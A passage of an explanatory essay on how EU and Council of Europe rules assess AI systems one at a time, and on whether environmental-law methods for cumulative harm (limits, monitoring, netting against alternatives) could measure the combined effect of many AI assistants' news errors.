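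## What AI rules assess now and proposals to assess the total

Similar answers from many AI systems can help or harm the public, depending on what all the systems do together. Europe's AI rules are among the world's most detailed, but under them companies and regulators mostly assess one system, model or service at a time.

### A thousand copies of one tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that turns recordings of town council meetings into short news reports, and a thousand local news websites buy it. The reports are accurate, but to keep them short the tool leaves out routine payments to contractors.

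Suppose a contractor is overcharging 20 of these towns. Before the websites bought the tool, each town's reporter had a 20 percent chance of noticing and publishing the story. If the reporters worked independently, the chance that at least one would expose the contractor was 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. Once all 20 websites rely on the tool instead, the chance is zero.

An assessor who studies one website will find that it missed a story it would probably have missed anyway. Its readers may even be better off, since they now get an accurate report of every meeting, and any coverage is a gain in towns that had no reporter. To weigh these gains against the loss, somebody has to look at what all the websites left out.

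### Low-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk each one poses. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a short guide to the law, describes four tiers: prohibited uses, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems of minimal or no risk, which the Act does not regulate. High-risk systems include many of those that select job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of these systems before selling them, and in most cases they check their own compliance.

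The council-meeting tool is not on the high-risk list. The websites may have to tell readers that AI wrote the reports, unless an editor reviews them and takes responsibility for them. Neither the seller nor the websites have to consider what happens when a thousand sites use the same tool.

When the European Commission adds new kinds of system to the high-risk list, it must consider how widely people use them. This is the closest the tier system comes to assessing total harm. But the Commission can add a system only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and a missed story about a contractor is unlikely to qualify. Smuha criticised the 2021 draft for this restriction, and for judging the risk of each system "in an isolated manner" without considering the cumulative or long-term effects of widespread use. The final law kept the same basic design.

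The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026), the changes delay many of the high-risk rules, prohibit some further uses and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI in regulated products has until August 2028. Slovenia's communications regulator notes that the Act keeps its risk-based approach (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*).

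Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. People who worry about aggregate harm object instead that it demands too little of low-risk ones. The amendment leaves the tiers in place, so it satisfies neither side.

### What "systemic risk" means for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and the strictest of these rules concern "systemic risk". The term comes from finance, where it describes failures that spread, as when one bank fails and brings down others, so it seems like it should cover the combined effect of many AI systems.

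Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act defines systemic risk much more narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread through products that other companies build on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the systemic risks.

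The Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly because of its reach. It presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. A model used only by the thousand news websites would be well below that threshold.

The word "specific" causes more trouble. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it and reluctantly conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This reading excludes even serious risks if they are equally large in older models.

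This gives an odd result for invented facts, because better models usually produce fewer of them. Suppose an old model answers a million questions a day and gets 10 percent wrong, while its successor answers ten million and gets 5 percent wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong answers has risen from 100,000 to 500,000. A developer could say the new model has reduced the risk, and for each answer that would be true. Hacker and colleagues mention the possible reply that people are more likely to act on an advanced model's errors because those errors sound more convincing, but they think this argument would apply only narrowly at best.

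The definition also makes a model's status depend on its competitors. If a better model comes out, the old one may no longer be among the most advanced and so lose its classification, even if just as many people still use it for the same purposes.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. It names four systemic risks that they must consider: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code lists "compounding effects" among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues find that it clearly concentrates on the four named risks.

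If the council-meeting tool runs on one of the largest models, the developer of that model will have to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but will have little reason to examine what happens to local news when a thousand websites leave out the same payments.

### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires the company behind each one to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its own service. These include risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public health. Article 35 requires the company to reduce those risks, and independent auditors check its work.

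Hacker and colleagues prefer this approach to the AI Act's because a risk can count even if it has no effect on the market and does not come from the newest technology. The approach clearly covers false information about elections. But the company still starts its assessment from its own service, and neither article requires it to add its competitors' effects.

The size limit leaves another gap. Four AI search tools with 40 million users each could together reach up to 160 million people, depending on how many use more than one, yet none of the four companies would have to make an assessment. The Irish forestry rules had a similar weakness, since neighbours could each plant just under the limit.

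ChatGPT easily passed the limit, with 159.1 million people using its search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest rules. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits, and that OpenAI must provide data about it. They expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. One is presumably how far the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

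The designation also affects OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Under recital 118, a company whose model is part of a very large platform or search engine is presumed to have met its systemic-risk duties if it follows the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies examine how the model and the platform affect each other, since a mistake that matters little in a private test may matter a great deal when it appears at the top of millions of search results.

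Article 35 also provides for a yearly public overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, prepares it with the Commission and published the first one in November 2025. The overview is the only regular review under these laws that covers risks across companies. The Board draws largely on the companies' own reports, though it can use other information. If twenty companies each report that their assistant has a negligible effect on local newspapers, the overview will probably leave newspapers out. To find the combined effect, the Board would have to add up the readers that newspapers lose to all twenty assistants.

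### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, has a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method grew out of a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute in London, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021).

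Under the proposal, the team that develops or uses a system starts by answering a long questionnaire about its purpose, its setting and the harm it might do. The answers generate a report on which risks to examine and how much effort to spend on them. The team then consults the people the system may affect, assesses the likely harm with them, and plans how to reduce it. Finally, it sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system meets its goals. The team repeats parts of the process as the system or its surroundings change.

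Unlike the two EU laws, the proposal includes questions about cumulative impacts, but a project team is badly placed to answer them. The editor of one local website may not know who else has bought the tool, and is even less likely to know what the other websites have stopped reporting. The Canadian assessors had the same problem when they could not find out what other companies planned to build. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a version of the method in November 2024, but only as guidance, so governments do not have to use it.

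| Rules | What the assessor studies | Who assesses | Other systems' effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk tier | One system | Mostly its developer | No duty to add them |
| AI Act, largest models | One model | Its developer | No duty to add them |
| Digital Services Act | One large service | The company, then an auditor | No duty to add them, but regulators publish a yearly overview |
| Council of Europe proposal | One project | The project team | The team considers them, but nobody combines the answers |

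The council-meeting tool could pass the assessment in every row of the table. It is also an easy case for assessing the total, because one company sells all the copies and has a list of its customers, so a regulator could ask that company to study the combined effect. If the thousand websites bought similar tools from fifty companies, no company would have the full list.

### Public oversight borrowed from environmental law

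Several researchers have proposed ways to close this gap. Smuha starts by distinguishing three kinds of harm according to who suffers them. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that often misidentifies people with dark skin. A man whom they wrongly stop suffers individual harm. Collective harm, in Smuha's usage, is the sum of the individual harms to all the people they wrongly stop. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people the system never scans, has in living in a country that treats its citizens equally.

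These categories classify harm by who suffers it, not by whether it has one cause or many. A single biased system can cause societal harm if a national police force uses it. But Smuha thinks societal harm usually comes from widespread or repeated use, and that this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Several companies may have supplied parts of a system, several employees may have had a role in using it, and several organisations may use it at once.

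According to Smuha, lawsuits by individuals are a poor remedy because people may not know that a system has harmed them, may find the harm too small to be worth a court case, or may have agreed to the system in return for a service. All of this applies to readers of the council reports. They do not know that a story is missing, and the overcharging may cost each of them a few euros a year.

Smuha therefore borrows from environmental law. Besides the rights to information and to a court hearing, Smuha recommends requiring developers and users of AI to publish impact assessments that the public can comment on. A public agency would also monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency reports on the state of the environment. Monitoring would do most to reveal the problem with the council reports, because an agency could sample reports from all thousand websites, compare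 them with the councils' records and notice that the payments are always missing.

Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking such interests into parts, as existing indexes do. The paper does not examine how the environmental mechanisms have fallen short. Canada's experience suggests that compulsory, public assessments can still miss the total harm if each applicant studies only its own project.

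### When proportionate projects become disproportionate

Christofi (2023) applies cumulative assessment more directly to AI and other digital technology in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*. Few cities install all their cameras, sensors and algorithms under one plan. A transport company counts passengers, an energy company installs smart street lights, and the council tests software for detecting welfare fraud. One researcher counted 321 such initiatives in Amsterdam.

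Christofi treats residents' rights as the valued components and the projects as the sources of stress. The argument about privacy runs as follows:

1. European law lets public authorities restrict privacy if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim.
2. Many city projects meet this test, such as cameras that count pedestrians or noise meters that dim the street lights when people are loud at night.
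3. Each project puts some pressure on privacy, and the pressures add up.
4. Projects that are each proportionate may therefore restrict privacy disproportionately when taken together.

The argument's conclusion follows only if the harms grow faster than the benefits as projects accumulate, because the benefits add up too. If each project has a benefit of 3 and a harm to privacy of 2, ten projects have benefits of 30 and harms of 20, and the balance is as favourable as before.

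Christofi gives good reasons to think they sometimes do. Someone who combines several sets of data may be able to identify people whom no single set would reveal. People may also start to avoid places where they feel watched. Residents who dislike cameras in one square can meet in another, unless the city puts cameras in every square. That would affect their freedom of assembly as well as their privacy.

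Whether residents behave this way is less certain. Research in Amsterdam found that data collection made people feel uncertain and highly visible, but it did not find that they avoided public places as a result.

Existing law does little to reveal such effects. Under EU data protection law, organisations must carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk. Christofi finds no explicit duty to consider how a project will interact with others, and organisations don't have to publish their assessments. Courts are also reluctant to look ahead. In a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal declined to consider hypothetical future uses.

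Christofi proposes that cities first register their projects and publish the assessments they already have. The municipality would then assess its whole smart-city strategy before adopting it, with help from residents, other public bodies and data protection authorities. This is strategic environmental assessment applied to rights. A municipality is well placed to do it because it controls many of the projects and can pass local rules about others, but no public body has comparable control over a country's chatbots.

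### Why short experiments miss long-term effects

Assessing a total also requires evidence of what long-term exposure does to people. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research. *Ambient exposure* is what surrounds everyone, like the smoke in a city's air. *Personal exposure* is what each person takes in, which also depends on what they do. A woman who asks a chatbot about her symptoms has personal exposure to AI. A neighbour who never uses a chatbot can still have ambient exposure, because a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first.

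In a typical experiment, researchers give people one task with AI and measure the result soon afterwards. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Researchers may learn how AI affects people, but not how years of use change their mood, thinking or habits. The models may also have changed by the time the researchers publish.

A longer experiment could still miss harm, because AI often affects people who don't use it. Suppose researchers ask half the residents of the 20 overcharged towns to read the AI reports for a year and the other half to avoid them. Both groups pay the same inflated taxes, and neither hears about the contractor. The researchers would find no difference between the groups and might conclude that the tool did no harm. They would learn more by comparing these towns with similar ones whose websites did not use the tool.

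Parikh and colleagues recommend following large groups of people for years and using sudden changes, such as a new law or an update to a chatbot's safety filters. As an example, they outline a study of whether regular chatbot use leads to depression in teenagers. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds with no diagnosis of depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months. They would have to allow for the possibility that teenagers who are becoming depressed turn to chatbots for support, which could make chatbots look like the cause.

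The necessary data do not yet exist. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but Parikh and colleagues say that no nationally representative survey links people's AI use to their health. Companies have much more detailed records, but only of their own users, so the records leave out the non-users needed for comparison.

Parikh and colleagues write about health, but their distinction is just as useful for the information environment. The Reuters Institute's question about weekly chatbot use measures personal exposure, so it doesn't count people who read a newspaper article that AI wrote, or who live in a town where no reporter attends council meetings. Parikh and colleagues also warn against treating AI as a poison. Moderate use may help people even if heavy use harms them, so an assessor cannot assume that less exposure is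 always better.

### Testing one more system against the total

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) goes furthest in proposing a procedure for low-risk systems. Šucha is concerned that recommendation feeds, writing aids and assistants may together change how people think and feel, though each seems harmless. The paper calls these systems contaminants and describes a person's total exposure by how often and for how long they use AI, how strongly the systems are designed to influence them, how many different systems they use, and at what age.

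Šucha suggests that these exposures could weaken people's attention, emotional self-control, social ties, independent judgement and sense of identity, but separates research findings from conjecture. The evidence is strongest for judgement. For instance, people who rely on satellite navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory. Most of the evidence on attention consists of small or moderate correlations, and much of it concerns phones and other media rather than AI.

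For each hypothesis, Šucha names results that would count against it:

- The hypothesis about attention would be weaker if long-term studies found no change beyond people's existing traits, if populations with different exposure did not differ, or if the changes were fully reversible.
- The hypothesis about judgement would be weaker if people who delegate many decisions to AI remained just as good at the decisions they still make themselves.
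- The hypothesis about social ties would be weaker if heavy users of AI-mediated communication scored as well on tests of empathy as light users with the same amount of social contact.

These conditions are a strength, because warnings about technology often cannot be shown to be wrong. But not all of them are conclusive. If nearly everyone in a country uses AI heavily, researchers may find no difference between groups because there is no lightly exposed group left to compare.

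Šucha wants developers to carry out a *cumulative threshold analysis*, judging whether a new system might push a population past a critical level of exposure. Officials deciding on the forty-first farmer's permit face a similar question, but they know the river's limit. Nobody knows how many personalised feeds a teenager can use before their attention suffers, or whether any such threshold exists. The developer would also need to know which other systems people use, and it has an interest in concluding that its own system would not cross the threshold.

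The proposal for population monitoring avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on developers. Governments would add standard tests of attention, emotional control and independent decision-making to surveys they already run, such as the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. If scores fell, researchers would still have to find out whether AI was the cause, but they would have a baseline, which they cannot create later.

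Šucha also suggests using simulated populations to predict effects before long-term data arrive. A simulation can show what would follow from an assumption, for example that ten hours of use a week reduces attention by 1 percent a year, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

Hacker and colleagues propose a smaller change to the existing laws. They would drop the AI Act's requirements that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models and affect the EU market, and have companies consider collective harms such as widespread misinformation. They also describe a kind of systemic risk in which several models fail together. That category would cover five assistants that make the same mistake, but it is less clear that it would cover twenty assistants that answer correctly and together put a newspaper out of business, because none of them has failed.

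### What cities and regulators have tried

Amsterdam has taken the first step that Christofi recommends. Since 2021 the city has required organisations to report devices that collect data in public places, and it keeps a register of them. Officials can use the register to count the sensors in a neighbourhood, but not to learn whether the residents feel less free. In several Belgian cities, researchers have led residents on walks past cameras and sensors to hear their views on the devices. The walks are an inexpensive way to find out what worries people, though those who join may be more worried than most. Christofi's strategic assessment of a whole city was still a proposal in 2023.

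The EU has adopted parts of what Smuha wanted. Unlike the draft, the final AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach. Complaining helps only when somebody has broken a rule, and nobody has in the case of the council reports.

Šucha's ideas were untested when the paper appeared in April 2026. The paper proposes three years of pilot monitoring, with developers trialling cumulative assessment from the second year. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation would be weaker if the monitoring found no link between exposure and people's mental capacities. Parikh and colleagues have analysed an existing survey but not yet run the long-term studies they recommend.

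Researchers may get some of the missing data under the Digital Services Act, which now requires OpenAI to provide access to data about ChatGPT's search function. With good enough records, they could estimate how many people in each country saw a wrong voting date or read a summary without visiting the newspaper it came from. They would need the same records from the other assistants to work out the total.

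## Whether the environmental methods carry over to AI

Even with records from every assistant, a regulator would still have to decide what to do about the total. The case for treating it as environmental regulators treat a polluted river rests on five premises:

1. The contributors affect something that people share and want to protect.
2. Assessors can express the contributions in a common unit.
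3. Somebody can justify a limit on the total.
4. Assessors can trace contributions to their sources.
5. Some authority may lawfully cap contributions or refuse new ones.

If all five hold for AI, an authority can set a limit and divide it among companies. If only some hold, part of the method may still work.

Consider AI answers to news questions in an imaginary country of 40 million adults. Each week 4 million of them put five news questions to an AI assistant, which makes 20 million answers. Suppose 10 percent of the answers contain a factual error, and readers never find out about three-quarters of those errors:

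uncorrected errors = answers × error rate × share uncorrected

20,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 1,500,000 a week

These numbers are illustrative, though the figure of one adult in ten matches the Reuters Institute's survey. The volume would be higher if it included everyone who searches the web with AI. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, written for the consumer group Which?, reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 people that found more than half of British adults do so. The uncorrected share is the hardest number to estimate, because survey respondents can't report mistakes they never noticed.

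### A shared thing to protect

A sceptic could argue that the 4 million readers share nothing that needs protecting and can look after themselves. Fish in a river all live in the same water, but each person with a news question reads the answer alone and can ignore it or check it if they doubt it. Šucha, who defends the comparison with pollution, accepts that people use technology consciously and so differ from the passive victims of a chemical.

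Many people who get news from chatbots check what they read. About a third of the chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute's data ask chatbots to judge how reliable a source is. Those who click through to the original article are more likely than search users to be checking the facts. But readers can correct only the mistakes they notice. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about a third of American adults who get news from chatbots struggle to tell true claims from false ones. The calculation accounts for readers' checking through the share of errors left uncorrected. If readers caught half the errors instead of a quarter, the weekly total would fall from 1.5 million to 1 million.

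People who never use a chatbot are also affected by what other people know. A well-informed voter still lives under a government that less informed voters help to choose. Parikh and colleagues add that one person's use of AI can change what algorithms show other people.

Interpretation is harder to protect than fact. Two fair-minded journalists can agree on how much a budget gave to schools but disagree about whether it was harsh, so nobody can count the errors in answers to the second question. The first premise therefore holds only for answers that somebody can check against a record, and much of what people want from the news can't be checked that way.

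### A common unit for errors

A litre of water is the same whoever takes it, but errors vary in seriousness. Slightly misquoting a minister may matter only to the minister. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the test before the US midterms, Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on those dates could have lost the chance to vote.

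Researchers also disagree about what to count. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 81 percent of the answers in the study by the EBU and the BBC had at least one problem, however small. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Stanford researchers put 2,100 questions about the same day's BBC reports to six chatbots, and the best one answered 95.6 percent correctly. Applied to the imaginary country's 20 million answers, these rates give very different totals:

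| What counts as a fault | Reported by | Share of answers | Faulty answers a week |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Any problem | ASIS International | 81% | 16.2 million |
| A significant problem | EBU | 45% | 9.0 million |
| A factual error about elections | Bloomberg Government | 36% | 7.2 million |
| A major accuracy problem | EBU | 20% | 4.0 million |
| Wrong or outdated voting information | Bot Mutiny | 13.9% | 2.8 million |
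| An error that could mislead a voter | Bot Mutiny | 5.9% | 1.2 million |
| A wrong multiple-choice answer, best system | Stanford HAI | 4.4% | 0.9 million |

The tests also used different questions, products and dates, so the definitions don't explain the whole range. In the Stanford test, for instance, the chatbots chose from a list of answers. When they had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. If the best system's accuracy fell that much, it would be wrong about one time in five, close to the EBU's figure for major accuracy problems.

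The hazard index uses safe levels to combine different chemicals. Wrong deadlines have no safe level, but an assessor could give graver errors more weight. Suppose 1.9 million of the 2 million weekly errors are minor and 100,000 are grave, and a grave error counts as ten minor ones. The weighted total is 1.9 million + 10 × 100,000, or 2.9 million. Then an update halves the minor errors and doubles the grave ones. The number of errors falls from 2 million to 1.15 million, but the weighted total rises slightly to 2.95 million. Whether the assessment shows more or less harm depends on the weight, because if a grave error counted as only five minor ones, the weighted total would fall from 2.4 million to 1.95 million.

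Companies may also improve the number without helping readers. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, point out that the "impacts" in any assessment stand in for the harm people suffer and can come to differ from it. For example, an assistant could avoid all errors about polling dates by referring every voter to the local election office, without ever giving anyone a date.

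An assessor can limit these problems by publishing separate counts of grave errors, minor errors and refusals. These counts are enough to track the total over time. But dividing a limit among companies would require them to agree on how much weight each category gets, and companies whose errors are mostly grave would argue for giving grave errors a low weight.

### Compared with what people would otherwise read

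A factory's waste rarely makes a river cleaner, but an AI answer often leaves a person better informed. The total so far counts only mistakes. A fairer measure subtracts the mistakes that the same people would have picked up elsewhere:

net errors = answers × (AI error rate − error rate of the alternative)

If the 4 million users would otherwise have used a search engine that misled them 8 percent of the time, AI adds 400,000 errors a week, before corrections. If the search engine would have misled them 12 percent of the time, AI prevents 400,000.

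Some evidence suggests the net effect is close to zero. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,147 British adults researched political topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. The results were much the same in a follow-up with 1,711 people, in which the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive or to agree with the user. These were short sessions on four topics with models from 2024, so the result may not hold for breaking news or for years of use.

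When NPR and NewsGuard tested how AI products and search engines handle foreign propaganda, chatbots did better than search engines but AI summaries did worse, so the net effect can differ between two AI products from the same company. The scoring was generous to the search engines because, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with one good link and nine bad ones passed, though many readers would have clicked a bad one.

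One danger of netting is that gains for some people can hide losses for others. Stanford's six chatbots averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 88.9 to 91.3 percent on the other five services. When they couldn't find the Hindi article, they often answered from an English source on the same broad subject. Suppose that in the imaginary country AI prevents 360,000 errors a week among speakers of the main language and adds 160,000 among a minority. There are 200,000 fewer errors a week overall, but the minority is worse off.

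The other danger is a shifting baseline. Suppose search engines mislead people 8 percent of the time today. AI assistants then draw away newspapers' readers, some papers close, and search results get worse until they mislead people 12 percent of the time. An assistant that is wrong 10 percent of the time would then look like an improvement, even though people were better informed before. An assessor should therefore record how good the alternatives were at the start, and report gross errors as well as net errors, both overall and for each group.

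### A limit without a known threshold

The hypothetical river can spare 40 units, but nobody knows how many wrong answers AI systems can give before a country's elections or public health suffer, or whether such a threshold exists.

A limit doesn't need a natural threshold, however. The imaginary country could simply choose one, as Congress did for the air in clean areas, starting with a case where the harm is clear. It might decide that in the month before an election, no more than one adult in 1,000 should receive an uncorrected answer that could cost them their vote. That is 40,000 people. Suppose voters ask AI assistants 3 million questions that month about how to vote, one each. At the 5.9 percent rate in the midterm test, with three-quarters of the errors uncorrected, about 133,000 people would be misled. To meet the limit, the assistants would have to bring the rate down to

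40,000 ÷ (3,000,000 × 0.75) = 1.8 percent

The figure of one in 1,000 is a political choice, which creates a problem that does not arise with rivers. A government that sets a limit on false statements has an interest in which statements count as false, especially those about the government. The danger is much greater for questions about whether a minister lied than for polling dates and registration rules, which the law fixes and anyone can look up.

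A limit on the total also penalises growth. If use doubles at the same error rate, the total doubles to 3 million uncorrected errors a week, even if the new users switched from less accurate sources. The authority could limit the error rate instead, but then every product could meet the limit while the total kept rising. A limit on net errors would avoid both problems, but it would depend on a disputed estimate of what people would otherwise have read.

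Companies could also meet a limit by having their chatbots refuse more questions. In NewsGuard's yearly audits, the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. In August 2024, the chatbots were therefore wrong in 18 of every 69 questions they answered, or 26 percent. If the questions they refused were no harder than the rest, answering every question would have raised the share from 18 to 26 percent, about half the total increase, without the chatbots becoming any less reliable. Refusing often again would lower the share, but whether the public would be better informed depends on where people looked for answers instead.

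### Tracing errors to their sources

A sewage works is responsible for what comes out of its pipe, but a chatbot's answer can go wrong at several points, and the company doesn't control all of them. Stanford researchers classified 1,497 wrong answers and found that in 38.8 percent the chatbot had not found relevant material, and in 32.7 percent it had used a source on a similar subject with different facts. Some of the causes lie with other people. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its articles, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. Propagandists also publish false articles for chatbots to find.

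A regulator can still hold the company responsible for the answer, because the company decides what its assistant does when the evidence is poor. Similarly, a water company must supply safe water even when a farm has polluted the river it draws from.

Changes in the models are a bigger obstacle. CyberScoop reports that in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of two AI models had dropped to zero, although ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9 percent of the time. But in the October test before the midterms, ChatGPT got one voting question in ten wrong. The difference may come from the questions, the model or the date. If the authority in the imaginary country bases a company's share of the limit on its error rate in March, the product may be very different by June.

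Companies can also fix the specific failures a test finds without improving the rest of the product. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its AI summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. That helps anyone who asks the same questions, but it is little evidence of how the product handles the millions of others.

The remedy is to test continually, with new questions that the companies have not seen. The sample has to be large. To estimate a 10 percent error rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs

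1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,500 answers

from each assistant. Grave errors, which make up 0.5 percent of answers in the example, would take about 19,000 answers to measure to within a tenth of a point. Full Fact's fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Repeating questions is a good way to catch inconsistent answers, but 22 questions are far too few to estimate a national error rate.

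### Where AI may be easier than a river

In some ways, an official would find AI easier to deal with than a river, because a few companies may supply the models behind many products. Suppose the country's 20 million answers come from four assistants. Supplier A runs one that gives 12 million answers and sells its model to the companies that run two others, which give 3 million and 1 million. Supplier B runs the fourth, which gives 4 million. The authority can reach the source of 80 percent of the answers by talking to Supplier A, whereas the Chesapeake Bay programme has to persuade thousands of farmers.

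An update can also reach every copy of a model at once, whereas a river may take decades to recover after pollution stops. If supplier A cuts its model's error rate from 10 to 8 percent, the country gets 320,000 fewer wrong answers the next week. But a bad update spreads just as fast, and a better model may not help if the fault lies in the search for sources, as it did in most of the Stanford errors. Two assistants that share a model may search for news differently.

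Finally, AI companies usually have records of what their systems told people. No official knows which fish met which drop of polluted water, but a company's logs can contain each question, the answer and whether the user clicked on a source. Parikh and colleagues point out that companies control this information, whereas governments require polluters and drug makers to report theirs. Each advantage therefore depends on access:

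| Advantage | Data an assessor would need | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Which model each assistant uses, and how many answers it gives in the country | Models that people run on their own computers |
| Usage logs | A random sample of news questions and answers without names, with clicks on sources | What people believed afterwards, and everyone who doesn't use AI |
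| Updates that reach every copy | Dates of changes, and a chance to test the old and new versions on the same questions | Changes in the news sources that the assistant searches |

The logs are sensitive because people reveal their politics and worries when they ask about the news. A government that could read them might do more damage than the errors do. A safer arrangement would let independent researchers analyse a sample on the companies' own systems and take away only the totals.

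### Free speech and the power to refuse

The fifth premise is the weakest because most places require no permit for an AI assistant. A legislature would first have to create a permit requirement and then reconcile it with freedom of speech.

A cap on errors would restrict true answers too. Suppose a company gives 3 million answers a week, including 225,000 uncorrected errors, and its share of the national limit is 160,000 errors a week. It would use up its share on the fifth day. A sewage works could store its waste until the following week, but the company can't hold back only its wrong answers because it doesn't know which ones they are. It would have to stop answering news questions for two days, and nine out of ten of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

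In the United States such a cap would face a challenge under the First Amendment. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues for protection on two grounds: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett has expressed doubt about the second ground, asking whether the output of such algorithms reflects the kind of editorial judgement the Amendment protects.

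Courts have not settled whether a language model's output is speech. The first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to call the output speech, and the case ended in a settlement (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). But the same court accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. That right is the bigger obstacle to a cap, because it protects the 4 million people asking questions even if a chatbot has no editorial judgement. Without it, a government could order chatbots to acknowledge only two genders, an example given in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

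First Amendment protection does not rule out all regulation. AEI, a think tank, notes that companies can still face defamation claims and that much depends on a law's purpose. But most wrong answers about the news defame nobody, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Even milder rules can fail in court. *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (Charles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge relied on the First Amendment to block a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements.

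A limit on how much people use may have a better chance than a limit on what they read. California's SB 976 limits children, by default, to one hour a day of algorithmically personalised feeds. In August 2026 a federal court declined to block it while the companies' challenge continues. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, calls the ruling badly wrong and says the science doesn't support the law. The law is also very different from a limit on news answers for adults, and an hourly limit would cut off accurate and inaccurate answers alike.

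European law gives governments more room to restrict information. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but lets states restrict it by law where this is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including protecting health and the rights of others. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar guarantee and requires restrictions to be proportionate. The accuracy of news in general is not on the Convention's list. A government could justify a rule against misleading voters about how to vote by citing their right to take part in elections, so that rule would be easier to defend than a quota on all news errors. A court would also ask whether a milder measure would work, such as making assistants link to the election office.

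The fifth premise therefore probably fails in the United States for a cap on the total, and holds in Europe only for narrow subjects where the harm is clear. Governments can still publish measurements, fund reporting and decide which AI tools their own offices use.

### What each method needs

The environmental methods do not all depend on all five premises:

| Method | Premises needed | Failure it would probably repeat |
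|---|---|---|
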